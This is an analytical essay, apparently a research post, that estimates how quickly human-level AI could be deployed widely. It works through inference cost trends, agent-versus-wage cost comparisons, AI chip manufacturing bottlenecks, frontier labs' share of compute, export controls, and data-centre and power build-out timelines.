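Newer models can also reach a given score with fewer tokens. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) relays a reply to Ord from Epoch AI's Jean-Stanislas Denain. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens to score about 27% on a set of university-level mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with 5 million. However, OpenAI charged $14 per million output tokens for GPT-5.2, compared with $4.40 for o4-mini, so the cost fell only from about $190 to $70. That is still equivalent to a more than 4-fold drop per year.

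Another reply is that extra inference lets labs reach human-level AI sooner. Suppose a lab reaches human level by spending 100 times what customers can afford, and costs then fall 10-fold a year. Affordable human-level AI arrives two years later, but it might have arrived on that date even if nobody had built the expensive version. The objection is therefore a weaker reason to expect wide deployment to come late. It still counts against the claim that wide deployment would follow the first human-level model with little delay, because the expensive version makes that first model arrive earlier.

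### An agent's cost compared with a professional's wage

A task that takes a professional eight hours at $75 an hour costs the employer $600. This comparison assumes that an agent uses 2.7 million tokens on the same task, the amount per working day implied by Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's AI workforce. Prices for agents are harder to compare because agents read many tokens for each one they write. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), some Apple engineers may use up to $300 of tokens a day, which would buy about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from the open model Kimi K2.6. That is $60 or $12 per million output tokens, apparently including the cost of what the agent reads.

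At $60, one attempt costs $162. Suppose the agent succeeds half the time, and a person spends an hour checking each attempt. If every new attempt has the same chance of success, then

cost per accepted result = ($162 + $75) ÷ 0.5 = $474

The agent is cheaper, but not by much. Changing one or two assumptions at a time can reverse the result:

| Case | Tokens per attempt | Price per million | Success rate | Cost per accepted result | Cheaper |
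|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2.7 million | $60 | 50% | $474 | Agent |
| Reliable agent | 2.7 million | $60 | 90% | $263 | Agent |
| Unreliable agent | 2.7 million | $60 | 25% | $948 | Person |
| More reasoning | 8 million | $60 | 50% | $1,110 | Person |
| More reasoning, cheap model | 8 million | $12 | 50% | $342 | Agent |
| Ten times the tokens | 27 million | $60 | 50% | $3,390 | Person |

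The general condition for the agent to be cheaper is

token cost + checking cost < success rate × cost of the person

The condition is the same if the employer has the professional do the task after the agent fails once. In the starting case, the agent needs to succeed about 40% of the time. At a 50% success rate, it can use up to 3.75 million tokens. The cheap model in the table saves money only if it succeeds as often, which is doubtful for difficult work.

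Whether AI is cheaper than a person depends as much on wages as on the model. If the professional and the reviewer each cost $15 an hour, each accepted result in the starting case costs $354, nearly three times the $120 the employer would pay a person. An agent that replaces a programmer in California may therefore be too expensive to replace one in a country with much lower wages.

Checking also limits how far the cost can fall. If tokens became 13 times cheaper, the starting case would cost about $175, including $150 for the reviewer. Making tokens free would then save only another $25 per result, while a more reliable agent or quicker checks could save much more. Another comment on Roodman and Bye's article makes a similar point, that the cost of retries, checks and human approval probably falls much more slowly than the cost of a benchmark answer.

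Company spending is further evidence that agents are worth paying for, at least in software. Apple's limit of $300 a day is half the wage in this example, though any spending is on top of the engineer's salary. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's employees averaged about 1 million output tokens a day, which would cost about $60 at the same price. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at what outside customers would pay, has recently doubled about every month. These figures suggest that token prices are not deterring these employers, but they don't establish that an agent can replace the person using it.

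### Hardware suited to agents

A token can cost far more to produce in a long task than in a short conversation. In its study of the compute crunch, Epoch AI estimated how much text the world's Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips could generate with Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion parameters. It modelled arithmetic and data movement separately, then adjusted the results to match 111 real test runs.

| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Output of all the chips, tokens per second |
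|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

When the amount of text grows 16-fold, output falls 40-fold, because the chips have more text to process and each conversation's stored context takes up more memory. By Epoch AI's figures, that context grows from about 280 megabytes at 8,500 tokens to over 4 gigabytes at 128,000. Programming agents often work with contexts of this length, so estimates based on short chats can make these agents look much cheaper than they are.

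Each step of an agent's task usually begins with nearly the same text as the step before, so a well-designed system can save a lot of computation by storing the processed context and reusing it. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis points out that this strains memory and the connections between machines. The system must store many long contexts, often moving some to slower memory, and send each request to a machine that can quickly reach the context it needs.

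*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which measures capacity for such work by counting memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined this index with chip sales and found that capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. Rated 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of it could support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. If the cost per unit of compute had stayed the same, the hardware cost of a given amount of agent work would have fallen by about 43%.

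The gain comes from newer chips, so a lab has to buy or rent them to benefit. The gain is also less certain than the two figures suggest, because Epoch AI's May study, which used a different method, projected that capacity would grow 3.4-fold a year for both short and long contexts. Rental prices rose during 2026, which kept some of the savings from reaching customers.

Buyers may soon have better evidence. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models and hardware, now replays real programming sessions to measure how many agents a system can run at once per megawatt of power while meeting speed targets. That number is much closer to what an employer or a lab needs to know than a count of H100e.

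### How long a high initial cost would last

If human-level work at first costs R times as much as a person's, and its cost falls by a factor of g each year, it will match the person's after

years = ln R ÷ ln g

The table compares four rates of decline. The 3-fold rate includes only better algorithms, 10-fold is the top of the range from Gundlach and colleagues, and 13-fold is Roodman and Bye's average. The last column starts at 75-fold a year, slows steadily over two years to 4.7-fold a year, and stays there.

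| Initial cost relative to a person | 3-fold a year | 10-fold a year | 13-fold a year | 75-fold, slowing to 4.7-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 25 months | 12 months | 11 months | 7 months |
| 100 times | 50 months | 24 months | 22 months | 16 months |
| 1,000 times | 75 months | 36 months | 32 months | 32 months |

If prices fall at the rates that Epoch AI and Gundlach and colleagues observed for the cheapest models, a tenfold premium would probably last about a year, a hundredfold premium about two years, and a thousandfold premium about three. Two years is roughly the time it takes to build a large data centre. The 3-fold column is more relevant to scarcity than to price, because it shows how quickly a lab could run more AI workers without adding chips.

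These estimates may be too optimistic for professional work. Nearly all the evidence comes from short questions with definite answers, and developers have strong reasons to make those questions in particular cheaper to answer. At Zhu's market-wide rate, even a tenfold premium would take over three years to disappear. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, by the software company CatalystNeuro, reports a much faster recent decline. Using costs per task from Artificial Analysis, it finds that a given level of ability costs about a thirtieth of what it did a year earlier. At that rate, a hundredfold premium would disappear in 16 months. But no comparable record yet exists for work that takes a person days and that only an expert can judge.

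The delay would also differ between employers. Suppose a day's work by a human-level model initially cost $6,000, and the price fell 13-fold a year. The model would take about three months to become cheaper than a lab researcher who costs $3,000 a day, 11 months for a worker who costs $600 a day, and 18 months for one who costs $120 a day.

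## How fast the supply of AI chips can grow

Better algorithms let a lab run perhaps three times as many AI workers each year on the same chips. To grow faster than that, it needs more chips, so it must take over chips that others are using or wait for manufacturers to make new ones. Taking over existing chips is quick, but it stops working once the labs have most of the world's supply. Manufacturing can keep adding chips after that, but it depends on factories that take years to build.

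### How an AI chip is made

An AI chip contains one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that sit beside the dies and feed them data. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design most of the world's AI chips, but one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all of them, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). TSMC makes many dies at once on a wafer, a disc of silicon 12 inches across, and then cuts them apart. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the memory. TSMC joins the dies and the memory on a shared base in the last main step, advanced packaging. It calls its version CoWoS, for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate.

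A chip passes through these steps in a few months. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components assumes that TSMC completes a logic wafer about ten weeks before the finished chip ships and starts packaging about eight weeks before. Getting delivered hardware running took the cloud company CoreWeave about three more months in early 2025, but only weeks by the end of that year. If factories had spare capacity, a lab could therefore be using new chips well within a year of ordering them.

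When the factories are full, the wait is much longer. A logic plant takes two to three years to build, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*. TSMC has to construct a cleanroom, a large hall with almost no dust in the air, before it can install the equipment. The most complex machines print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them.

Memory makers are also short of cleanroom space, and HBM uses it up quickly. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a SemiAnalysis report, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) estimate that HBM needs about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory, and that the ratio could approach four with the new HBM4 generation. A manufacturer that wants to sell more HBM must either give up a good deal of ordinary memory production or build another plant. Nvidia has also asked for HBM4 speeds that manufacturers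 struggle to reach without throwing away many faulty parts.

Packaging also needs new buildings and machines, but TSMC has expanded it fastest. Its packaging capacity rose from around 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to around 70,000 two years later. Other firms, such as Amkor and ASE, can also do some of the packaging.

### How the shortage moved from packaging to wafers

In late 2024, packaging was the tightest constraint on the supply of AI chips, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was easier to get. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, about 38% of HBM in the last quarter of that year went to buyers other than the four big chip designers. That share fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling HBM before the United States restricted exports.

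In 2025 the supply of both packaging and memory nearly doubled, and the four designers used almost all of it.

| Input | 2024 | 2025 | Growth | Four designers' share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging capacity at year-end, wafers a month | 35,000–40,000 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9-fold | Over 90% |
| HBM sales | $18 billion | $35 billion | 1.9-fold | Over 90% |
| Advanced logic wafers | 2.5 million | 3.8 million | 1.5-fold | About 12% |

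From these shares, Epoch AI concluded that packaging and memory, but not logic, had limited AI chip production in 2025. The shares alone are weak evidence, because AI chips are almost the only products that use HBM and CoWoS, so their designers would buy most of the supply even in a glut. Reports from sellers are more convincing. In December 2025 a Micron executive called the memory shortage "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in 25 years in the industry. Epoch AI thought HBM was perhaps the most binding constraint then.

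In 2026 the shortage reached logic wafers. Phones and personal computers had used most of TSMC's 3-nanometre production, the company's most advanced when it began in 2023. ("3-nanometre" names a generation of manufacturing technology and no longer measures any part of the chip.) Then Nvidia's Rubin, Google's newer TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 moved to the 3-nanometre process at about the same time. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI will take just under 60% of 3-nanometre wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027, including wafers for the processors and networking chips that AI servers need.

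The jump from 12% to 60% overstates the change, because the 12% is a share of all 3- to 5-nanometre wafers, and only about 37% of those were 3-nanometre wafers in 2025. Most of the rest were 5-nanometre wafers, including the variant Nvidia uses for its Blackwell chips. Although AI still uses well under half of the world's advanced logic wafers, it uses most of the kind that the newest designs require.

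TSMC could have prepared for the shortage of AI chips by investing sooner. The AI boom began in late 2022, but the company's capital spending did not exceed its previous peak until 2025. In January 2026, its managers told investors that TSMC's wafer supply was a bigger bottleneck for AI than electricity, according to StatementDog's transcript, *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. By October, the gap between supply and demand was still large, and chief executive C.C. Wei could not predict whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders while TSMC expanded, according to 郑's (2026) report on the company's third-quarter results, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*.

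Memory also remained scarce, so more wafers alone would not have ended the chip shortage. The packaging shortage had eased, though partly because TSMC saw no reason to build more packaging capacity than its wafers could fill.

### Yearly additions and the installed stock

Despite these shortages, production has grown quickly. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months.

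Epoch AI had published a higher figure in January, 3.3-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. That estimate fitted a single trend to sales from 2022 onwards, so it included 2023, when quarterly sales of capacity grew roughly sixfold a year as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100. Over four years, 3.3-fold annual growth multiplies production by almost 120, and 2.5-fold growth by 39. The lower rate is the better guide for forecasts, since the 2023 surge began from a very small base and has not recurred.

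Both numbers describe additions, the new capacity sold in a given period. The installed stock is everything sold so far, minus whatever owners have retired. A lab that wants to run more AI workers draws on the stock, which grows according to

stock at the end of the year ÷ stock at the start = 1 + additions ÷ stock at the start

The stock can therefore keep growing even if annual additions stay flat. It tripled during 2025 to about 20 million H100e, so additions that year were about 13 million. The table compares two possible futures.

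| End of year | Stock if additions grow 2.5-fold a year | Growth over the year | Stock if additions stay at 13 million | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 53 million | 2.7-fold | 33 million | 1.7-fold |
| 2027 | 137 million | 2.6-fold | 47 million | 1.4-fold |
| 2028 | 345 million | 2.5-fold | 60 million | 1.3-fold |

If the additions stopped growing, the stock would still triple between 2025 and 2028. If they kept growing at the recent rate, it would increase 17-fold.

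These are counts of chips sold, and some are not yet running. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* tracks chips that are ready to install and does not subtract retired ones. Retirements matter little while the stock grows this fast, but delays in putting chips into service matter more. About 16 million H100e were operating at the end of 2025 if chips take three months to go into service, or about 12 million if they take six.

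Additions appear to have slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant. Any slowdown could also be a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had not recorded any sales of Rubin by the end of July 2026. By contrast, Epoch AI reported in November that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, had doubled its shipments in a single quarter to 2 million H100e.

The 2.5-fold growth comes from both better chips and more of them. Performance per chip has improved about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, so to sustain that growth, manufacturers must also produce about 1.6 times as many chips each year. Analysts expect planned expansions to bring packaging capacity to 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, which would make the year's average about 1.6 times that of 2025. But larger chips take up more of each packaging wafer, so the number of chips would probably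 grow more slowly.

### The headroom argument

A frontier lab's compute can grow faster than the world's for as long as other companies hold chips that it can acquire. Frontier labs' headroom is the share of the world's AI compute that they don't use but could acquire. In May 2026, Epoch AI's Josh You estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic used only 15% to 20% of operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI published estimates for five labs in September. The last column below divides each estimate by 16 million H100e, which is the operating stock if chips take three months to install.

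| Lab | Compute at the end of 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval | Share of operating stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |
| All five | 6.1 million | | 38% |

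You suggests some likely uses for the remainder but does not try to account for all of it. Smaller developers train language models, and many companies run open-weight ones. Others use AI chips for images, audio, biology or robotics. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute and assigns half of its share to its cloud business, and in mid-2025 Meta used about half of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show. Some of the remainder runs frontier models, since Microsoft and other cloud companies sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on hardware that the table leaves out. You thinks this hardware could add as much as 5% of the world total.

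To show how quickly the headroom could disappear, You supposes that the two leading labs start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year, while the world total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

share after t years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)ᵗ

The labs' share doubles to about 40% in two and a half years and passes 80% within five. It would reach 100% after about five and a half, so the labs' growth must slow before then.

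The world total now seems to be growing about 2.6-fold a year, more slowly than You assumed. OpenAI's growth may be slowing too. The company has forecast that its electrical capacity will reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of the year, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025, its capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year. Leading chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, so its compute would grow 3.5-fold a year. That is still about a third faster than the world total, so the illustration remains reasonable.

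The headroom runs out sooner with more labs competing. If all five labs grew a third faster than the total, their combined share would rise from 38% to 80% in about two and a half years, reaching 80% during 2028.

After that, the labs' compute could grow only about as fast as the world's. By You's calculation, keeping up fourfold growth would then require spending on chips and data centres to more than double every year, which is plausible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Even so, You expects progress to continue, because the stock of chips would keep growing even with flat spending, chips would still improve, and labs could train new models with the compute they had.

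If a human-level model arrived when OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the world's compute, they could in theory increase their compute up to fivefold by acquiring everyone else's chips, without waiting for new factories. If they had 80%, they could increase it by at most 25%. The argument that compute would cause little delay is therefore stronger if human-level AI arrives soon.

Even now, a fivefold expansion is out of reach, because Google and Meta have frontier labs of their own and earn money from the chips they use for other things. But a lab can still acquire a lot of compute quickly. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100 chips, and part of Colossus 2. The price was up to $15 billion a year, possibly well above the usual rate. The deal didn't reduce the five labs' combined room to expand, because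 one of them already owned the chips.

### Whether supply could grow faster

A human-level model would give AI chip buyers a strong reason to outbid others for scarce inputs, most obviously phone makers. Chiam and colleagues estimate that phones will use 437,000 of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers in 2026. Giving a quarter of those to AI would yield about 700,000 more Rubin chips or 1.5 million more of Google's TPU v7. Since a TPU v7 counts as 2.3 H100e, that is at most about 3.5 million H100e, or a tenth of what 2.5-fold growth would add during the year. By 2027, AI would already be using 86% of these wafers, so buying all the others would increase its supply by only a sixth.

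If sales of phones, computers and other consumer devices fell by a quarter, memory makers could use the freed wafers to meet only about 20% to 27% of 2026's demand for HBM. The freed ordinary memory would equal nearly 80% of that demand in bits, but HBM needs three to four times as much wafer capacity per bit. Chiam and colleagues expect sales to fall by 10% to 15% and believe that memory makers have already planned for this. Ordinary memory has also become so expensive that it is about as profitable as HBM under existing contracts, so AI companies would probably have to pay more before manufacturers switched.

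The 2.5-fold growth already includes gains from better chip designs, so designs would speed it up only if they began to improve faster than before. Some past gains came from using fewer bits for each number, since halving the bits roughly doubles a chip's speed. AI developers have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or even 4, which leaves little room to go lower. Newer designs also need more HBM, which is scarce. Rubin has 50% more HBM than the first Blackwell chips, and its successor, Rubin Ultra, will have about four times as much as Rubin. The extra memory is valuable for agents, but a given supply of HBM is then enough for fewer chips.

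Designers could avoid the 3-nanometre shortage by making more chips on 5-nanometre lines. Nvidia still makes its Blackwell chips this way and will ship more of them than Rubin chips in 2026. This is probably the easiest way to get more logic dies quickly, but the chips would use more electricity for the same work and would still need memory. TSMC is also converting some of its 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre wafers, which reduces the number of 5-nanometre chips it can make.

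New factories will bring more relief, though much of it will come in 2027 and 2028. TSMC has about 25 construction projects under way, as 张 reported in *台积电法说会*, an account of the company's October earnings call. Over the next few years it plans to build 13 plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan and another five or six abroad. The schedule for 3-nanometre wafers is as follows:

| Plant | Start of volume production |
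|---|---|
| New plant in Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Second plant in Arizona | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Additional plant in Tainan | First half of 2028 |
| Second plant in Japan | 2028 |

TSMC also expects to double its output of 2-nanometre wafers, the next generation, in 2027. Phones are moving to 2-nanometre chips, which will free some 3-nanometre capacity for AI. Even so, Chiam and colleagues predicted in March 2026 that TSMC would fall short of demand for two years.

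If a human-level model appeared in 2027 and demand for chips jumped, a plant that TSMC began in response would not open until 2029 or 2030. Until then, chips would come from plants it had already started. TSMC bases the number of plants it builds on its customers' orders, so deployment would go faster if customers had expected such a model and ordered chips years ahead. TSMC reacted slowly to the first three years of the AI boom, which suggests that it might not build enough, but its current expansion suggests that it has become less cautious.

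By 2030, EUV lithography machines could become the limit on the supply of AI chips. In *Deep Dive on the 3 Big Bottlenecks to Scaling AI Compute* (2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, SemiAnalysis's chief executive Dylan Patel estimated that ASML makes about 70 of these machines a year and will make about 100 a year by 2030. Making one gigawatt of AI chips a year takes 3.5 machines. Dwarkesh Podcast puts the resulting limit at about 200 gigawatts of new AI compute a year. That would take 700 machines, including many that ASML sold in earlier years.

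That ceiling is far above current production. At the efficiency of Nvidia's GB200, the 13 million H100e sold in 2025 would need about 11 gigawatts. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year and chips became 40% more energy-efficient each year, the gigawatts added annually would grow 1.8-fold a year and reach 200 in about five years. ASML's output is therefore unlikely to slow the present trend significantly until around the end of the decade. It would stop a much faster expansion sooner, because ASML would need time to increase production.

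Rival manufacturers could increase supply slightly. Samsung has won orders for Tesla's AI chips and has begun supplying parts for Nvidia's data-centre products. Intel has US government support, and Google and Amazon already use its packaging for some of their chips. But analysts usually put TSMC's share of advanced manufacturing at around 90%, so if all its competitors doubled their output, the world's supply would rise by only about a tenth. The biggest newcomer, a chip-making project called Terafab started by Tesla and SpaceX, may not compete much with TSMC, which is discussing whether to use Terafab's capacity on the condition that TSMC runs the factory.

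### Export controls and dependence on Taiwan

The new chips will not be equally available in every country. According to Epoch AI, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. US export controls restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, and the United States and its allies also restrict the machines and memory that Chinese manufacturers need to make their own. Huawei, which uses a separate supply chain, accounted for roughly 6% of the AI chips sold in 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total AI compute, though the figure could be as low as 290,000 or as high as 1.6 million.

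Export controls can also leave finished chips unused. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200 chips in stock at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese customers who could not yet receive them. A more recent US policy requires exporters of the H200 to show that sales to China will not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*. A Chinese lab that trained a human-level model could therefore have much more trouble than an American lab getting enough chips to deploy it widely.

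Dependence on Taiwan is a danger to every lab. A war, a blockade or a severe earthquake could stop most production of new AI chips at once, and the plants in Arizona and Japan could replace only part of it. Chips already in data centres would keep working, but at current growth rates most of the stock is less than a year old. If such a disaster had stopped all sales at the end of 2025, the world would have had 20 million H100e at the end of 2026 instead of about 53 million.

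## How fast data centres and electricity can be added

AI chips need a building with enough electricity and cooling to run them. Estimates of how long this takes range from under two years to more than four, mainly because people start counting at different points. Epoch AI counts from the start of construction on empty land and estimates under two years. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026) of SemiAnalysis count from when the developer buys the land, and write that delivery can then take more than four years.

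### The steps in building a large site

Going by those two figures, the work before construction can take over two years. The developer has to buy land, get permits and find a source of electricity. It can work on all of these at once and order equipment before finishing any of them.

| Step | Typical time | What can happen at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Land and permits | Months to years | Power applications, equipment orders |
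| Grid connection | 7 to 10 years in several US cities, less elsewhere | Everything else |
| On-site gas turbines | Several years for a new order | Everything else |
| Transformers and switchgear | Over a year, and 3 to 5 years for some high-voltage parts | Permits, construction |
| Building shell | About a year | Equipment and chip orders |
| Cooling, wiring and chip installation | About 5 months after the roof is on | Construction of the next building |

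The slowest chain of steps determines when a data centre can open. Suppose permits take 8 months, the building shell 12 and the final installation 5, for a total of 25 months. A transformer that takes 18 months to arrive causes no delay if the developer orders it on the first day. A grid connection that takes five years would leave the finished building without power for almost three years.

Large companies therefore order transformers long before they start building. GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric have already sold the next three to four years of output from their main product lines, and buyers of on-site power systems commonly pay 10 to 15% in advance to hold a place in the queue. A company that decided to build only after seeing a human-level model would join the back of the queue. Manufacturers could not shorten the queue quickly, because expanding production takes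 two to three years.

Skilled labour is also scarce. Developers in Abilene, Texas, pay inflated wages and house workers on site. Prefabricated modules reduce the need for labour by moving some of the work to factories, but delays still occur. In New Jersey, the developer DataOne used them to try to build a 50-megawatt data centre for the cloud company Nebius in four months. Late deliveries added two months, and the cooling and electrical systems took much longer to install than the shell. The job took 10 or 11 months, which Knuhtsen and colleagues still consider very fast. Construction generally seems to be speeding up. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), based on weekly satellite monitoring of 138 US projects, reports that build times have fallen by five months for projects that break ground.

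### One site on schedule and one delayed

The AI infrastructure company Crusoe began work at Abilene in the second quarter of 2024. The site is the first of seven in Stargate, a $500 billion programme involving OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), the Abilene site will have eight buildings, each with 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, and will draw 1.2 gigawatts including cooling. The power comes from on-site gas and the grid, which includes local wind farms.

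Epoch AI has also tracked the computing capacity in operation:

| Date | Capacity at Abilene (H100e) |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | 0 |
| September 2025 | 130,000 |
| December 2025 | 250,000 |
| May 2026 | 510,000 |
| November 2026 (forecast) | 1 million |

Abilene's first chips were running about 16 months after construction began, and the whole site is expected to take about two and a half years. Because the developer opens the buildings one by one, OpenAI could use a quarter of the site nearly a year before its expected completion. Abilene would cost $38 billion at New Carlisle's cost per watt, or $50 billion at New Carlisle's cost per unit of computing capacity.

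OpenAI planned to expand the Abilene data centre to 2.1 gigawatts, then decided to put that capacity elsewhere. Microsoft took over an adjacent 900-megawatt site, so the cancelled expansion probably reduced global capacity only slightly.

Another Stargate site, in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, has gone much worse. Its developers planned 2.2 gigawatts, all from on-site gas, and applied for air permits in November 2025. They divided the power supply into two systems, each with estimated emissions just under the 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year that would trigger a stricter review. State officials calculated that the systems could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. After receiving about 7,000 public comments, they ordered a hearing and postponed their decision by three months.

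Oracle then replaced the turbines with fuel cells, which would emit only about 37 tons. But the fuel cells also need gas, and the site has no pipeline. New Mexico refused to let one cross state land, and in May 2026 federal regulators opened a full review of the route. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the site in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect no power there until 2029. On-site generation avoids the wait for a grid connection, but permits and fuel supply can still delay it.

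### How quickly the largest sites are growing

Since mid-2024, the power capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months (2.3-fold growth a year), and the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months (3.3-fold), according to Epoch AI. The annual growth factor for computing capacity is about 1.4 times that for power, which fits the 40% annual improvement in the energy efficiency of leading chips.

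Both trends depend on estimates from permits, company statements and satellite images. Epoch AI infers a building's power from the size of its cooling equipment, and the true cooling capacity could be half or twice the estimate. When it has no better evidence, it assumes a building starts operating 150 days after the roof is finished. The dates for any one site are rough, but errors of this size matter less for a record that grew about elevenfold in under two years.

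Known plans fall slightly short of the trend. The largest site that Epoch AI expects at the start of 2028 is Meta's Hyperion, with computing power equivalent to 3.7 million H100 chips, whereas the trend would reach about 5 million. The plans are therefore three or four months behind, though some companies may not have revealed their largest projects yet.

### Forecasts for 2027

Total capacity added matters more for deployment than the speed of a record site, because one site can be built quickly while most other projects run late. In *Datacenters 2027*, Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) forecast that builders will add more than 50 gigawatts worldwide in 2027. They identify 40 campuses in advanced construction that will together deliver over 24 gigawatts that year. Most are more than half finished and already have their outdoor cooling and electrical equipment.

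The investor Brad Gerstner, responding to an earlier SemiAnalysis forecast of 43 gigawatts, expects only about 25 gigawatts, a number he called a hunch. If the 40 campuses open on time, his forecast leaves about one gigawatt for several hundred other sites in advanced construction, so many of them would need to face long delays for it to be right.

SemiAnalysis sells data to investors and companies in this industry. Its article puts the leases that data-centre customers signed in 2026 at $1.3 trillion in the heading but slightly under $1 trillion in the text. The lower total covers only binding leases, which may explain the difference. Knuhtsen and colleagues point out that their forecast for the hyperscalers' own North American sites at the end of 2026 moved by only about 1% in six months, but this doesn't show that the forecast is accurate.

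Some other forecasts are higher and some are lower. Morgan Stanley expects worldwide data centre IT capacity to rise from 136 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to 316 in 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Forecasts 316 GW of Worldwide Data Center IT Capacity* (2026). EconoTimes' *AI Data-Center Capacity Set to Nearly Double as Grid Limits Tighten* (2026) reports that the property company JLL expects a rise from 103 to 200 gigawatts by 2030. TechInsights' *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (2026) gives a cautious estimate that just over 100 gigawatts will be added in five years.

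Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, found it plausible in *Scaling Intelligence* that AI data centres would exceed 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. They started from about 5 gigawatts in the United States, which they assumed was half of the world's total.

| Forecast | What it covers | Gigawatts added per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ontiveros and colleagues | All data centres, 2027 | Over 50 |
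| Morgan Stanley | All data centres, 2027 to 2030 | 45 on average |
| Gerstner | All data centres, 2027 | 25 |
| JLL | All data centres, to 2030 | 20 to 24 on average |
| TechInsights | All data centres, five years | Just over 20 on average |
| Epoch AI and EPRI | AI only, to 2030 | About 18 on average |

The averages are probably higher than their forecasters would expect for 2027, because construction is growing and more capacity should be added in the later years. *AI Data Center Demand Outstrips Supply by 12 GW* (ANI, 2026) reports that the investment bank Jefferies counted only 8.9 gigawatts of new capacity in 2025. Annual construction would have to grow 2.4-fold two years in a row to reach 50 gigawatts in 2027.

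The most pessimistic reports are about the United States. Wilkins's *Almost Half of US Data Centers That Were Supposed to Open* relays a Bloomberg story from April 2026 about widespread delays and cancellations. Of the 21.5 gigawatts that companies had announced for 2027, only 6.3 were under construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that Sightline Climate, the research firm behind such figures, misses many sites. Sightline counted about 5 gigawatts under construction for 2026, but SemiAnalysis finds more than that at just two hyperscalers.

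The evidence from individual sites makes 25 gigawatts look too low. But 50 would leave little allowance for delays like those in New Jersey and New Mexico, so 30 to 45 seems more likely.

### Whether electricity will run short

Data centres used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency. The *Global Data Center Report (2026)* from IDCA, an industry body, now puts the share at 2%, or 67.7 gigawatts on average. Another 50 gigawatts, running constantly, would raise world electricity use by about 1.5%. In the United States, data centres already use 6% of the country's electricity. If half of the 50 gigawatts went there, US consumption would rise by about 5% in a year.

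The difficulty is getting that much power to particular places. Amazon plans to expand its New Carlisle site to 2.2 gigawatts, according to neonvagabond.xyz's *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*. El Paso Electric, a utility with 465,000 customers, has a peak load only slightly higher, at 2.4 gigawatts. A developer can wait years for a grid connection or gas turbines on that scale.

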